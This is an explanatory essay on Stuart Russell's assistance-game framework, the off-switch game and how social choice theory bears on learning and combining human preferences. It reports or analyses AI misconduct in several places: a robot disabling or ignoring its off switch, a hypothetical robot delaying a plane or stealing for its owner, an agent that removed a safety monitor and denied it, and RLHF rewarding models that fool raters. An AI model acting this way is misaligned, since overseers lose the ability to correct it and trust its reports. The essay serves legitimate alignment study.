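# Stuart Russell's call for interdisciplinary work on human preferences in beneficial AI

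## Assistance games and Russell's case for involving other disciplines

Computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "beneficial AI" for artificial intelligence whose only objective is to realize human preferences, which the machine does not know at the start and has to learn from human behavior. He holds that computer scientists cannot complete the design of such machines alone, because the machines must account for the fact that people disagree with one another, make mistakes and change. He looks for help from moral philosophy, economics, psychology and social choice theory, the formal study of how individual preferences or votes can become a collective decision.

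Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

### The trouble with fixed objectives

*Human Compatible* (2019), Russell's book for general readers, starts from the way AI researchers define success. They count a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, and since machines have no objectives of their own, people supply them. Russell calls this the standard model. Control theorists, economists and statisticians also write down a cost, a utility or a loss and then optimize it. Russell objects that outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, people almost never write down what they want completely and correctly, and that the same mistake in an objective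 does more harm when the machine is more capable.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. In *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*, an essay for *Time* magazine, Russell compares the general problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

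Russell's main real-world case is social media, where algorithms that maximize clicks can raise their score by making users more predictable. In the book, he blames such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, which is a stronger claim than his argument needs. In a later chapter on digital humanism, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes only that they may be contributing to polarization, and he cites a magazine article he co-wrote for the mechanism.

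Russell illustrates the problem of control with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any fixed objective gives a machine a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the objective once it is switched off.

### Three principles and a game

Russell proposes three principles to replace the standard model. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of evidence about them is human behavior.

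Russell uses "preferences" broadly to mean a person's ranking of whole possible future lives, including other people's lives, rather than the choice of one product over another. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he argues that people do not want to become helpless, so a machine that served their preferences would sometimes refuse to tie their shoelaces. This broad definition answers many objections, but it also means that nobody can write such a ranking down and no machine can observe one directly.

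The assistance game turns the principles into mathematics. Researchers first called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In its simplest form a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on some parameters, θ, which the person knows and the machine does not. The machine picks the actions with the highest expected total payoff, averaging over the values of θ that it considers possible. It begins with a prior probability for each value and revises these by Bayes's rule each time the person does something:

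P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

Standard inverse reinforcement learning also infers goals from behavior, but the person just does the task. In an assistance game, the person responds to the machine's presence and may act partly to teach it.

The factor P(action | θ) is a theory of how people behave. It gives the probability that someone with preferences θ would act in this way, and without it the machine can learn nothing from watching. In the interview, Russell gives the example of an onlooker watching a stranger withdraw money from a cash machine. If the stranger steps back and does it all again, the onlooker may suspect a trick to get round the withdrawal limit, until they notice a film camera and realise the stranger is an actor. Each revision relies on knowing how customers, thieves and actors tend to behave, so an onlooker who is wrong about this would draw the wrong conclusion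 from accurate observations.

Russell points out that uncertainty about θ does not by itself change how a machine should act. A machine that can never learn more about θ may as well average the possibilities and treat the result as certain. It has a reason to hold back only when it expects the person to provide more evidence.

### The off-switch result

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) applies this reasoning to the coffee problem. A robot is considering an action but is uncertain how much it would benefit a human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The paper proves that if the human is rational, meaning they allow the action exactly when it is beneficial, the robot never does worse on average by waiting. It does strictly better if it assigns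 some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The reasoning matches a familiar theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

To illustrate the result with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose a robot assigns probability 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −10. The human knows which is true but makes the wrong decision with probability *e*.

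| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

If the human never makes mistakes, deferring is worth 4 more than acting. This advantage shrinks as the human's error rate *e* rises, and it reaches zero at *e* = 0.4. Above that rate, ignoring the human is better by the robot's own estimate of what is good for the human.

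The threshold follows from the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the robot gives probability *p* to the action being good, with the same stakes of +10 and −10, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. For a robot inclined to act, deferring is better only if *e* is below 1 − *p*, meaning the human is less likely to err than the robot. A robot that is 95 percent confident will disregard anyone it expects to be wrong more than 5 percent of the time. The safety of the design therefore depends partly on how often people err. The machine will override sound objections if designers set *e* too high, and obey orders it should question if they set it too low. As an example of the second problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

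The human in their paper is easier to live with than one who errs at a constant rate. This human errs mostly when little is at stake, and permits an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's willingness to permit the action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Δ increases when the human is discerning and the robot is uncertain, and decreases when the robot is confident and the human often overrules it.

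Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants does less good for its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also concede that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide.

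Later work has relaxed the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human irrationality, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. It also criticizes the original game's assumptions of normal distributions and noisy rationality as typically unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a human of limited rationality who sends the machine signals, and find that the machine's uncertainty is still necessary for it to leave the switch alone. But uncertainty is not always sufficient, since the robot in the table is thoroughly uncertain and still ignores the human at *e* = 0.5.

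### From the design to the other disciplines

Russell's call for outside help follows from this dependence on facts about people. Premise by premise, it runs:

1. Machines should serve human preferences.
2. People cannot write their preferences down, so machines must infer them from behavior.
3. People are many, fallible and changeable.
4. Other disciplines have studied these facts for centuries.
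5. AI researchers therefore need those disciplines.

The off-switch arithmetic supports the middle of the argument well, because the machine's conduct does depend on how people err. But the first premise is already a disputed position in moral philosophy, so Russell has assumed an answer to a philosophical question before inviting philosophers to contribute. The step from 4 to 5 is also loose. Centuries of study need not have produced anything an engineer can use, and AI researchers could in principle read the literature without working alongside the people who wrote it.

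The call took some years to reach this form. The 2015 research agenda, which Russell and colleagues drafted with input from a conference that year, already describes the research as "by necessity interdisciplinary". So does the open letter that went with it, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which more than 8,000 people signed. But Russell and colleagues mostly wanted economists, lawyers and ethicists to work on the consequences of AI: unemployment, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They asked ethicists to contribute to the design itself only by helping to write simplified rules for cases such as a car in a critical situation. They listed inverse reinforcement learning among the long-term technical topics and didn't connect it to other disciplines, except to remark that researchers might try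 different models of human cognition or imitate the way people acquire ethical values.

By 2019 the other disciplines had become central to the design. After setting out the theory for one machine and one rational person, *Human Compatible* turns to real people in a chapter called "Complications: Us". Russell concedes at its opening that humanity is "not a single, rational entity" (quoted in Goodreads' *Human Compatible Quotes*). He describes people as envious, inconsistent and unstable, among other things, and calls for ideas from psychology, economics, political theory and moral philosophy. In the same chapter he calls it naïve to expect AI researchers to find the answers unaided (p. 213) and admits that he has not read most of the relevant literature. He urges his colleagues to attend to the long debates over utilitarianism (p. 222) and sets a joint problem for AI, psychology and neuroscience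 (p. 233).

The 2015 invitation went to whole disciplines, but the digital humanism chapter lists open problems and names scholars who have worked on them, which makes it easier to act on and to check. Russell says the question most relevant to moral philosophy and the social sciences is how a machine should act when its actions affect several people, and he cites John Harsanyi, Robert Nozick and Amartya Sen on parts of it. On preferences that change over time, he refers readers to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew.

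### Does the invitation come too late?

In a 2019 review of *Human Compatible* for *Nature*, the ethicist David Leslie praised the book's emphasis on ethics but called its account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". He objected that Russell reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality, meaning skill at choosing means to given ends, and then asks readers to fear superintelligent machines that behave like idiots, such as a domestic robot that roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child. This raises a more basic problem for the interdisciplinary project. If Russell has already defined a person as a bundle of objectives and reason as the pursuit of them, the humanities can only fill in the values of θ and have no say in whether θ is a good description of a person.

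Russell's texts allow a reply to the first half of this objection. He uses the cat-roasting robot to illustrate what goes wrong when engineers adopt the instrumental definition for machines, and he proposes dropping that definition and counting a machine as beneficial to the extent that it achieves *our* objectives. He also writes that he is not trying to defend utility theory as a model of human behavior, and that people could not possibly behave rationally when they cannot even find the right moves on a chessboard. He notes that altruism fits the theory easily, but grants that an analysis confined to individuals misses something essential about people who sacrifice themselves for a group.

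Russell has less to offer on the second half. He imagines someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. His robot can satisfy this person's preference for some pizza over none, and it treats the rest as an inconsistency that no machine can help with. This is sensible for pizza, but applying it to someone torn between duties means deciding in advance which part of the person's thinking counts. A philosopher who rejects that decision disagrees with the framework itself, whereas Russell words his call mostly as a request for help completing it.

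### Assistance games in practice

For most of their history, assistance games were toy problems with around ten possible goals on a small two-dimensional grid. Solving a larger one requires a usable model of the human and planning under uncertainty about the payoff, which researchers consider intractable in general. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), by a Berkeley team that includes Russell, addresses both difficulties in the building game Minecraft. A human player sees the blueprint of a house, but the assistant does not and has to work out what to build from the player's moves. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows more than 10^400 goals. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

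A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most of its moves early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One neural network estimates which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. A tree search, like those used to master chess and Go, then uses these estimates to plan.

The team tried eight models of the human. Two assumed that people pursue their goal roughly optimally, and one of these approximated the noisy rationality assumed in the off-switch paper. Both predicted real players badly and built much faster than people do. Models that only imitated recordings of five people predicted individual moves well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning. After ten minutes it had completed 75 percent of a house, compared with 80 percent for real players.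 This is mixed evidence for Russell's call. The choice of human model mattered a good deal, as he would expect, but the engineers got a workable one from 18 recorded sessions and a search algorithm, while the existing theory of choice did poorly.

With that simulated human, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3 percent and saved the human around four actions. The team then tested real players, who each built the same house once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three helpers, in random order. Players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

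These results show that large assistance games are solvable. They do not address the harder parts of Russell's program, because each game has only one person, who can see their goal and never changes it.

There is little public evidence about what leading developers do in practice, and the best of it dates from 2025. That year, Laidlaw and colleagues described assistance games as poorly studied. They wrote that the dominant approach was to pretrain a model on large amounts of data, fine-tune it on examples, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that human raters prefer. RLHF shares Russell's idea of learning from people, but it gives a model little reason to stay uncertain about what a user wants or to ask, and it can reward a model for fooling the raters. The Minecraft study does not show which method is better, because the team compared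 its assistant only with the fine-tuning stage and judged full RLHF hard to apply to the game.

Their plan for language models was still a sketch. The assistant would converse with a simulated user without knowing the user's task, and a second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed it. A language model would also play the user, perhaps with extra training on real conversations, so the system's theory of people would be whatever that model had learned from human text.

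## Acting for many people whose preferences conflict

The basic assistance game has only one person in it. Serving several people becomes difficult when one person's gain is another's loss. Russell does not think differing tastes cause much trouble by themselves. A robot in a vegetarian household only has to predict what its owners want to eat, and it can still cook meat for the neighbors if they borrow it for a weekend.

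### Loyal machines and the Somalia problem

The simplest policy is for a machine to ignore everyone except its owner, which Russell calls loyal AI. In his example, a robot named Robbie works for Harriet, who has agreed to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her anniversary dinner. Robbie could resolve the clash by arranging a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie will know that she would object, and won't do it. If she doesn't care, nothing in Robbie's objective rules out delaying the plane or stealing from strangers' bank accounts on her behalf.

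One remedy is strict liability, under which Harriet or the manufacturer would pay for any harm Robbie did, much as a dog's owner is liable in most US states when the dog bites a child. Robbie would then have a reason to keep Harriet out of trouble. But she would be in trouble only if someone traced the harm to Robbie, so Russell expects the robot to keep delaying planes undetectably. Rules also don't cover conduct that is legal but unpleasant. Robbie would cut in line at the supermarket, and would walk past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. People mostly don't exploit such loopholes, either because they understand the principles behind the rules or because they aren't clever enough to find the gaps. Russell predicts that a society with loyal machines would have to pass hundreds of new laws every day.

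He then considers the opposite design, a robot that gives everyone equal weight. In his example, Harriet comes home very hungry after a day without lunch, and Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, then leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it wouldn't be built and couldn't help anyone. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. He suggests that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid, or that society could compensate her for Robbie's time.

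In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that giving Harriet any extra weight could again lead Robbie to steal for her. Suppose Robbie could do 1,000 times as much good in Somalia as by cooking dinner. It would stay and cook only if its designers counted Harriet's well-being more than 1,000 times as heavily as a stranger's. But it would then do a stranger 1,000 units of harm to bring Harriet one unit of benefit, so no single weight solves both problems. People usually avoid this dilemma by treating harm to a stranger as worse than a failure to help, which would let Robbie stay and cook but forbid it to steal. A robot that ranks actions only by the sum of their results can't draw that distinction.

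Hanson also thinks Russell exaggerates the danger of loyal AI by imagining that only Harriet has an advanced robot. He argues that if most people had one, the other robots would watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it. His argument is plausible for theft, because the victim's robot has a reason to investigate. It is less convincing when many people are each harmed slightly, or when the other robots' owners would profit from cheating in the same way.

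### Leaving the conflicts to politics

A different objection is that aggregating preferences can be postponed. Without needing a theory of the common good, a machine could follow its user within legal limits and leave legislatures and courts to settle conflicts between people, as they do now.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a current design of roughly this kind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that the company itself aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Models instead follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's instructions outrank those of developers and users. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid conduct that is illegal or could contribute to catastrophe or physical harm. OpenAI reasons that if it trained models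 to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone.

OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 but kept this structure. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage that warns against a model privately deciding what a person "really" wants or what future society should choose.

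Russell's argument against strict liability does not apply directly to this design. His Robbie wants only what Harriet wants and treats the law as an obstacle, whereas OpenAI tries to train its models to respect the limits in letter and in spirit. The training is unreliable, though. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, Constantin adds, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, and the agent was not robbing strangers for a user. But it broke a limit and then denied it, which is the behavior Russell worries about.

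The design also contains more aggregation than the objection suggests, because every limit on what users may do to other people gives those people some weight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the Spec, models should attend to the circumstances of those affected and follow social norms, which would cover the supermarket line. Yet Mowshowitz points out that users can now explicitly override the principle about controlling side effects, although this may change little in practice. OpenAI's staff write and approve these provisions, with public feedback, so a company decides how much outsiders count where the law doesn't settle the matter. A chain of command is also less useful when people of equal rank disagree, such as family members who share a robot.

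### Harsanyi's theorem and its hidden premise

Russell's own starting point is to add up everyone's preferences. He takes this from the economist John Harsanyi, who defended preference utilitarianism, the view that right action maximizes the total satisfaction of people's own preferences. Harsanyi supported it with a proof, the social aggregation theorem. It concerns an agent acting on behalf of a group and makes three main assumptions:

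1. Each person's preferences among gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, so that a utility function Uᵢ represents them.
2. The agent's preferences obey the same axioms.
3. If everyone in the group is indifferent between two options, the agent is indifferent too.

The agent must then rank options by a weighted sum:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argues separately that an impersonal agent should make them equal.

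The second assumption is easier to dispute than it looks. Suppose a machine has one dose of medicine for two patients who would benefit equally. A coin toss scores no higher in the equally weighted sum than giving the dose to the first patient, though many people would consider the toss fairer. A defender of the theorem can reply that patients care about fair treatment, so their utility functions should already include it.

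Russell points out that Harsanyi also assumed, without saying so, that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the world. Research at CHAI generalizes the theorem to people whose beliefs differ. Russell explains the result with two children. Alice wants to go to the movies and expects rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and expects sun. Suppose Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8, Bob gives it 0.2, and the machine starts by weighting them equally. If it tosses a coin, each child has a 0.5 chance of getting their way. If it promises the movies in rain and the beach in sunshine, each child expects a 0.8 chance of getting their way, so both prefer this plan.

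A machine that never passes up a plan everyone prefers has to accept bets like this one, and its weights must then change as events unfold:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the person gave to what happened

If it rains, Alice's weight is proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. These become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to one. After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, Alice's weight is 16 times Bob's.

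Whether this is fair depends on what Bob has agreed to. It seems fine as a bet on one outing between people who understand the terms. But the new weights apply to every later decision, even those unrelated to the weather. Bob accepted only because he was wrong about the facts, and a machine with a better forecast would be taking a bet that, by its own forecast, he would probably lose. People would lose influence just because others had misinformed them. The machine could share its information first, which would remove some disagreements. It could also keep the weights equal and rely on its own forecast, but then it would sometimes reject a plan that everyone prefers. That is probably the smaller fault for a machine serving the public, since few people would knowingly bet their future influence on their forecasts.

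### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Equal weights mean little unless people's utilities are on the same scale. Russell asks how anyone could tell whether Alice values a pinprick and a lollipop at −1 and +1 or at −1,000 and +1,000. Either way, she would give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. The economist William Stanley Jevons concluded in 1871 that "every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind." Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, held that comparing utility between people is meaningless.

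The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that adding up people's utilities would be a bad idea even if we could compare them. He imagined a "utility monster" whose pleasures and pains are many times more intense than other people's. Maximizing the total would mean taking resources from everyone else and giving them to the monster. Russell takes the idea seriously. He observes that humans are utility monsters compared with rats and bacteria, whose preferences barely affect public policy.

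Russell is much less pessimistic than Jevons and Arrow about comparing one person's enjoyment with another's. If two people show nearly identical brain chemistry and behavior when they eat a lollipop, he finds it odd to insist that one enjoys it a million times more. He also suggests using a common measure such as time, for example by comparing a lollipop with five extra minutes in an airport lounge. He expects people's scales to differ, but usually not by very large factors. He thinks machines could start with broad prior beliefs about these scales and learn more from observation.

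The similarity argument is reasonable, but learning from choices will not help much in comparing the scales of different people's utilities. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by 1,000 leaves her choices the same, so P(action | θ) is equal under both scales and Bayes's rule does not change the machine's beliefs about which is correct. Using minutes of waiting in an airport as a common unit does not solve the problem, since Alice may hate waiting more than Bob does. Evidence from brains or facial expressions can change the machine's beliefs only if someone first supplies a theory of how such signals relate to well-being. Developing that theory is a job for psychologists and neuroscientists, although part of it, deciding what counts as equal well-being, is philosophical.

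A sum also depends on how many people it includes. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that if doubling a population is an improvement whenever it makes each person only slightly less happy, then repeating the step leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Russell suspects the theory lacks some basic axioms for such cases. He considers the question practical because people may ask machines for climate policies that affect population size.

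### Kindness, malice and envy

People also have preferences about one another's lives. Russell models this with "caring factors." Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a factor C_AB times Bob's, and Bob's is his own plus C_BA times Alice's. A machine that maximizes the sum therefore maximizes

(1 + C_BA) × Alice's well-being + (1 + C_AB) × Bob's well-being

Suppose, for example, that the machine is dividing a good and each person's well-being is the logarithm of their share, so that extra amounts matter less to someone who already has a lot. The best shares are then proportional to the two coefficients.

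| | C_BA (Bob's care for Alice) | C_AB (Alice's care for Bob) | Coefficients | Alice / Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 0 | 0 | 1 : 1 | 50 / 50 |
| Bob kind, Alice selfish | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 : 1 | 60 / 40 |
| Bob kind, Alice malicious | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 : 0.5 | 75 / 25 |
| Bob kind, machine ignores Alice's malice | 0.5 | 0 (−0.5 ignored) | 1.5 : 1 | 60 / 40 |

Bob ends up with less because he is kinder. Russell replies that Bob would be at peace with this result, and for readers who find that unrealistic, he suggests imagining that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. If Bob resented the difference, the model would need another term to represent his resentment. The third row, where Alice gains another 15 percent of the good by wishing Bob ill, is harder to defend. Harsanyi proposed leaving such preferences out of the sum because, he argued, goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone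 to help that person hurt another. Russell thinks designers can reasonably follow Harsanyi's proposal, with caution.

Malice is hard to exclude in practice because envy and pride have nearly the same mathematical form. Suppose Alice has no ill will but takes pride in being better off than Bob, and values the gap between them as much as her own well-being. If *a* and *b* are Alice's and Bob's well-being, her utility is *a* + (*a* − *b*) = 2(*a* − 0.5*b*). This is twice the utility of the malicious Alice in the table. Choices don't reveal the scale of a utility function, so a machine could not distinguish the two Alices by observing how they choose between different values of *a* and *b*.

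These feelings are also far more common than sadism. Russell repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children. A more ordinary example is the desire for what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods, such as an Olympic medal or a prestigious education, which people value partly because others lack them. Designers who exclude all preferences of this kind ignore a good part of what people strive for, but a machine that includes them will sometimes help one person by making another worse off. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists both positional goods and the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems.

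### Getting honest answers

So far the machine has known what everyone wants. Social choice theorists also study what happens when people can gain by misleading whoever combines their preferences. In the table above, Bob could raise his share from 40 to 50 percent by hiding his concern for a selfish Alice. An invented example with three outings shows that exaggeration can pay too:

| | Movies | Museum | Beach |
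|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

If both are honest, the machine chooses the museum and each gets 0.45. If Alice claims to care only about the movies, reporting 1, 0 and 0, the movies win with a total of 1 and she gets 0.55. But if Bob exaggerates in the same way, the movies and the beach tie, and a coin toss gives each of them 0.275 on average, less than the 0.45 they would have got if both had told the truth.

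*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, extends the assistance game to this problem. A robot watches several people demonstrate what they want, infers a payoff function for each, and then acts to maximize some combination of them, such as the total or the payoff of the worst-off person. Because each person wants a different result, they may give misleading demonstrations to get it, unlike the person in the basic game, who has every reason to teach the robot well.

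The paper adapts theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that no good general solution exists. Suppose people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstration, and designers want each person to have a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. Then any method that doesn't involve chance must either limit the robot to two possible courses of action or let one person dictate the result. Allowing the robot to randomize adds only mixtures of similarly restrictive methods.

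The researchers also tested a standard learning method on a small grid, where a robot inferred one payoff function from the pooled demonstrations of two simulated people. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when their preferences partly overlapped, but when the preferences did not overlap at all, a solver found a misleading demonstration that served that person better.

Economists often deal with misreporting by charging people for the effects of their reports on others. Fickinger and colleagues try to discourage lying without payments. In their proposal, people operate the robot themselves for a while and receive whatever their choices produce, so someone who pretends to prefer the museum has to spend time there. The robot also decides who takes control next and when to act on its own, and the researchers use this to reward people for revealing their full range of preferences.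 The deterrent works best against people who pretend to prefer their second choice. It doesn't stop Alice in the example above, because she exaggerates by going to the movies, which she enjoys. The model also settles the dispute over interpersonal comparison by assuming that everyone's utilities add up to the same total.

In 2024 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, Russell and others applied the same reasoning to language models in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Developers train these models on judgments from many people who disagree, so they are already combining preferences, whether or not they have thought about how. The paper argues that they should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, what form it should take and how to combine it. This is one of the more practical versions of Russell's call, because developers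 can use the theory to find out which desirable properties a given method lacks, though they must still decide for themselves which properties to give up.

### Did Russell dismiss the rival theories too quickly?

Everything above assumes that a machine should judge actions by their consequences. Russell defends this assumption (pp. 217–218) against the main alternatives, deontological ethics, which concerns the moral character of actions themselves, and virtue ethics, which concerns the character of the person acting. He argues that people build machines to bring about consequences and should therefore build machines that bring about consequences they prefer. He thinks rules and virtues are useful shortcuts, like a nautical almanac that saves sailors from redoing the astronomy at sea. He also calls it incoherent to object that consequentialism would have undesirable consequences, because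 they would only show that someone had misapplied the theory.

A deontologist can reply that this misses the objection that an action may wrong someone even if its overall consequences are the best available. The usual example is killing one person and using their organs to save five others. Russell answers that a utilitarian wouldn't consider such a policy, because it would make life intolerably insecure for everyone. But people feel insecure only if they know about the policy, and Russell himself argues, against strict liability, that a capable robot could act undetectably. A robot that disguised the killing as a natural death would save five people without making anyone feel insecure.

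Russell could answer that a secret killing still counts heavily against the plan, because the victim has preferences about what happens to them as well as about what they feel. But the five patients also want to live, so the killing still satisfies preferences better in total. A strong reply is to apply the calculation to the robot's design. People would refuse to live with machines that might secretly kill them, so the design with the best consequences is one that never considers killing them. Russell does accept that machines may do better by following rules. But this reply gives the deontologist most of what they wanted in practice, a machine that won't break the rule even when it calculates that doing so would be better.

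Russell also notes that machines, unlike people, have no individual rights that could conflict with a duty to help others, so people can require a robot to sacrifice itself. This argument removes a robot's permission to put itself first, but it does not affect prohibitions on killing or stealing, which exist to protect the victim.

Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, would object to the adding itself. They ask whether an action fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and they compare people's objections one at a time. On this view, no number of lollipops can justify torturing someone. Contractualists still need interpersonal comparisons to judge whose objection is more serious, and "reasonably" is hard to turn into a program. Russell can fairly say that utilitarianism is the most clearly specified proposal. He also considers giving each moral theory a probability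 and averaging their recommendations, but he doubts that such probabilities make sense, and says that people must resolve the uncertainty before they let machines make momentous decisions.

Developers have not waited for that, and they have drawn on the theories Russell passes over. Mowshowitz describes the five values in OpenAI's Spec as deontological principles and contrasts them with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. Russell could reply that both companies chose these approaches for their expected consequences, but they would still need to know which rules to adopt and when a rule should yield. The Somalia problem requires such an answer, because Robbie can stay home and still refuse to steal only if its designers treat harming people differently from failing to help them.

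## Learning preferences from people who make mistakes and change

A machine can combine people's preferences only if it has learned what each person wants. People's actions don't reliably show this, for at least four reasons, and each reason calls for a different response from the machine.

People may not know their own preferences. Some people find the durian fruit delicious and others compare it to sewage. Russell avoided tasting it before he published his book, so he did not know which group he belonged to. He could have found out by trying some, or a machine might have found out first by detecting a genetic predisposition to dislike the taste. Limited computing power can also make people uncertain about their preferences. A Go player who knows exactly what they want may still be unable to say which of two positions they prefer.

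People also act against preferences they do have. Lee Sedol, a former world Go champion, lost a match to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 after playing at least one move that guaranteed defeat. A machine that assumed he was rational would conclude that he wanted to lose, when in fact he could not calculate far enough ahead to win.

A person may have no preference on some matters, which is different from being indifferent. A school leaver who is indifferent between becoming a librarian and a coal miner would choose mining for an extra dollar a year, but one who cannot rank the two careers would probably still be unable to choose. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

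Finally, preferences change. Russell distinguishes this from updating, in which a person learns more about preferences they already had. Someone who tastes durian for the first time learns whether they like it, whereas a drug that altered their sense of taste would change the preference itself. An observer who sees only that someone has started buying durian can't tell which has happened.

### Why watching people is not enough

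Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot separate preferences from mistakes just by watching for longer. They divide a person into two parts. A reward function *R* scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner *p* turns those scores into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation:

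p(R) = π

The proof gives the machine perfect knowledge of π, so more data cannot help. For any reward function whatsoever, some planner produces exactly this behavior, because a planner can simply output π regardless of *R*. Lee's losing move therefore has several explanations:

| Reading | What Lee wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully competent | To play exactly the moves he plays, including the losing one | He does what he wants most |
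| Perfectly incompetent | To avoid exactly those moves | He does what he wants least |
| Indifferent | Nothing | He plays by reflex, whatever his goals |
| Sensible | To win | He plays very well but cannot calculate far enough |

All four readings fit every move he has ever made.

Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program contains enough information to work out π, and a few extra lines can turn π into one of the absurd readings, for example by scoring whatever the person does as 1 and everything else as 0. The absurd readings are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

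Favoring simple explanations does not rule out the exact opposite of a person's true preferences either. If the sensible explanation of the person's behavior is a planner *p* pursuing a reward function *R*, a machine can replace *R* with −*R* and *p* with a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever reward function it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behavior is the same and the program is barely longer.

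These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible reading is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe each human bias in detail. Even if this is false, simplicity couldn't distinguish the sensible reading from its reverse.

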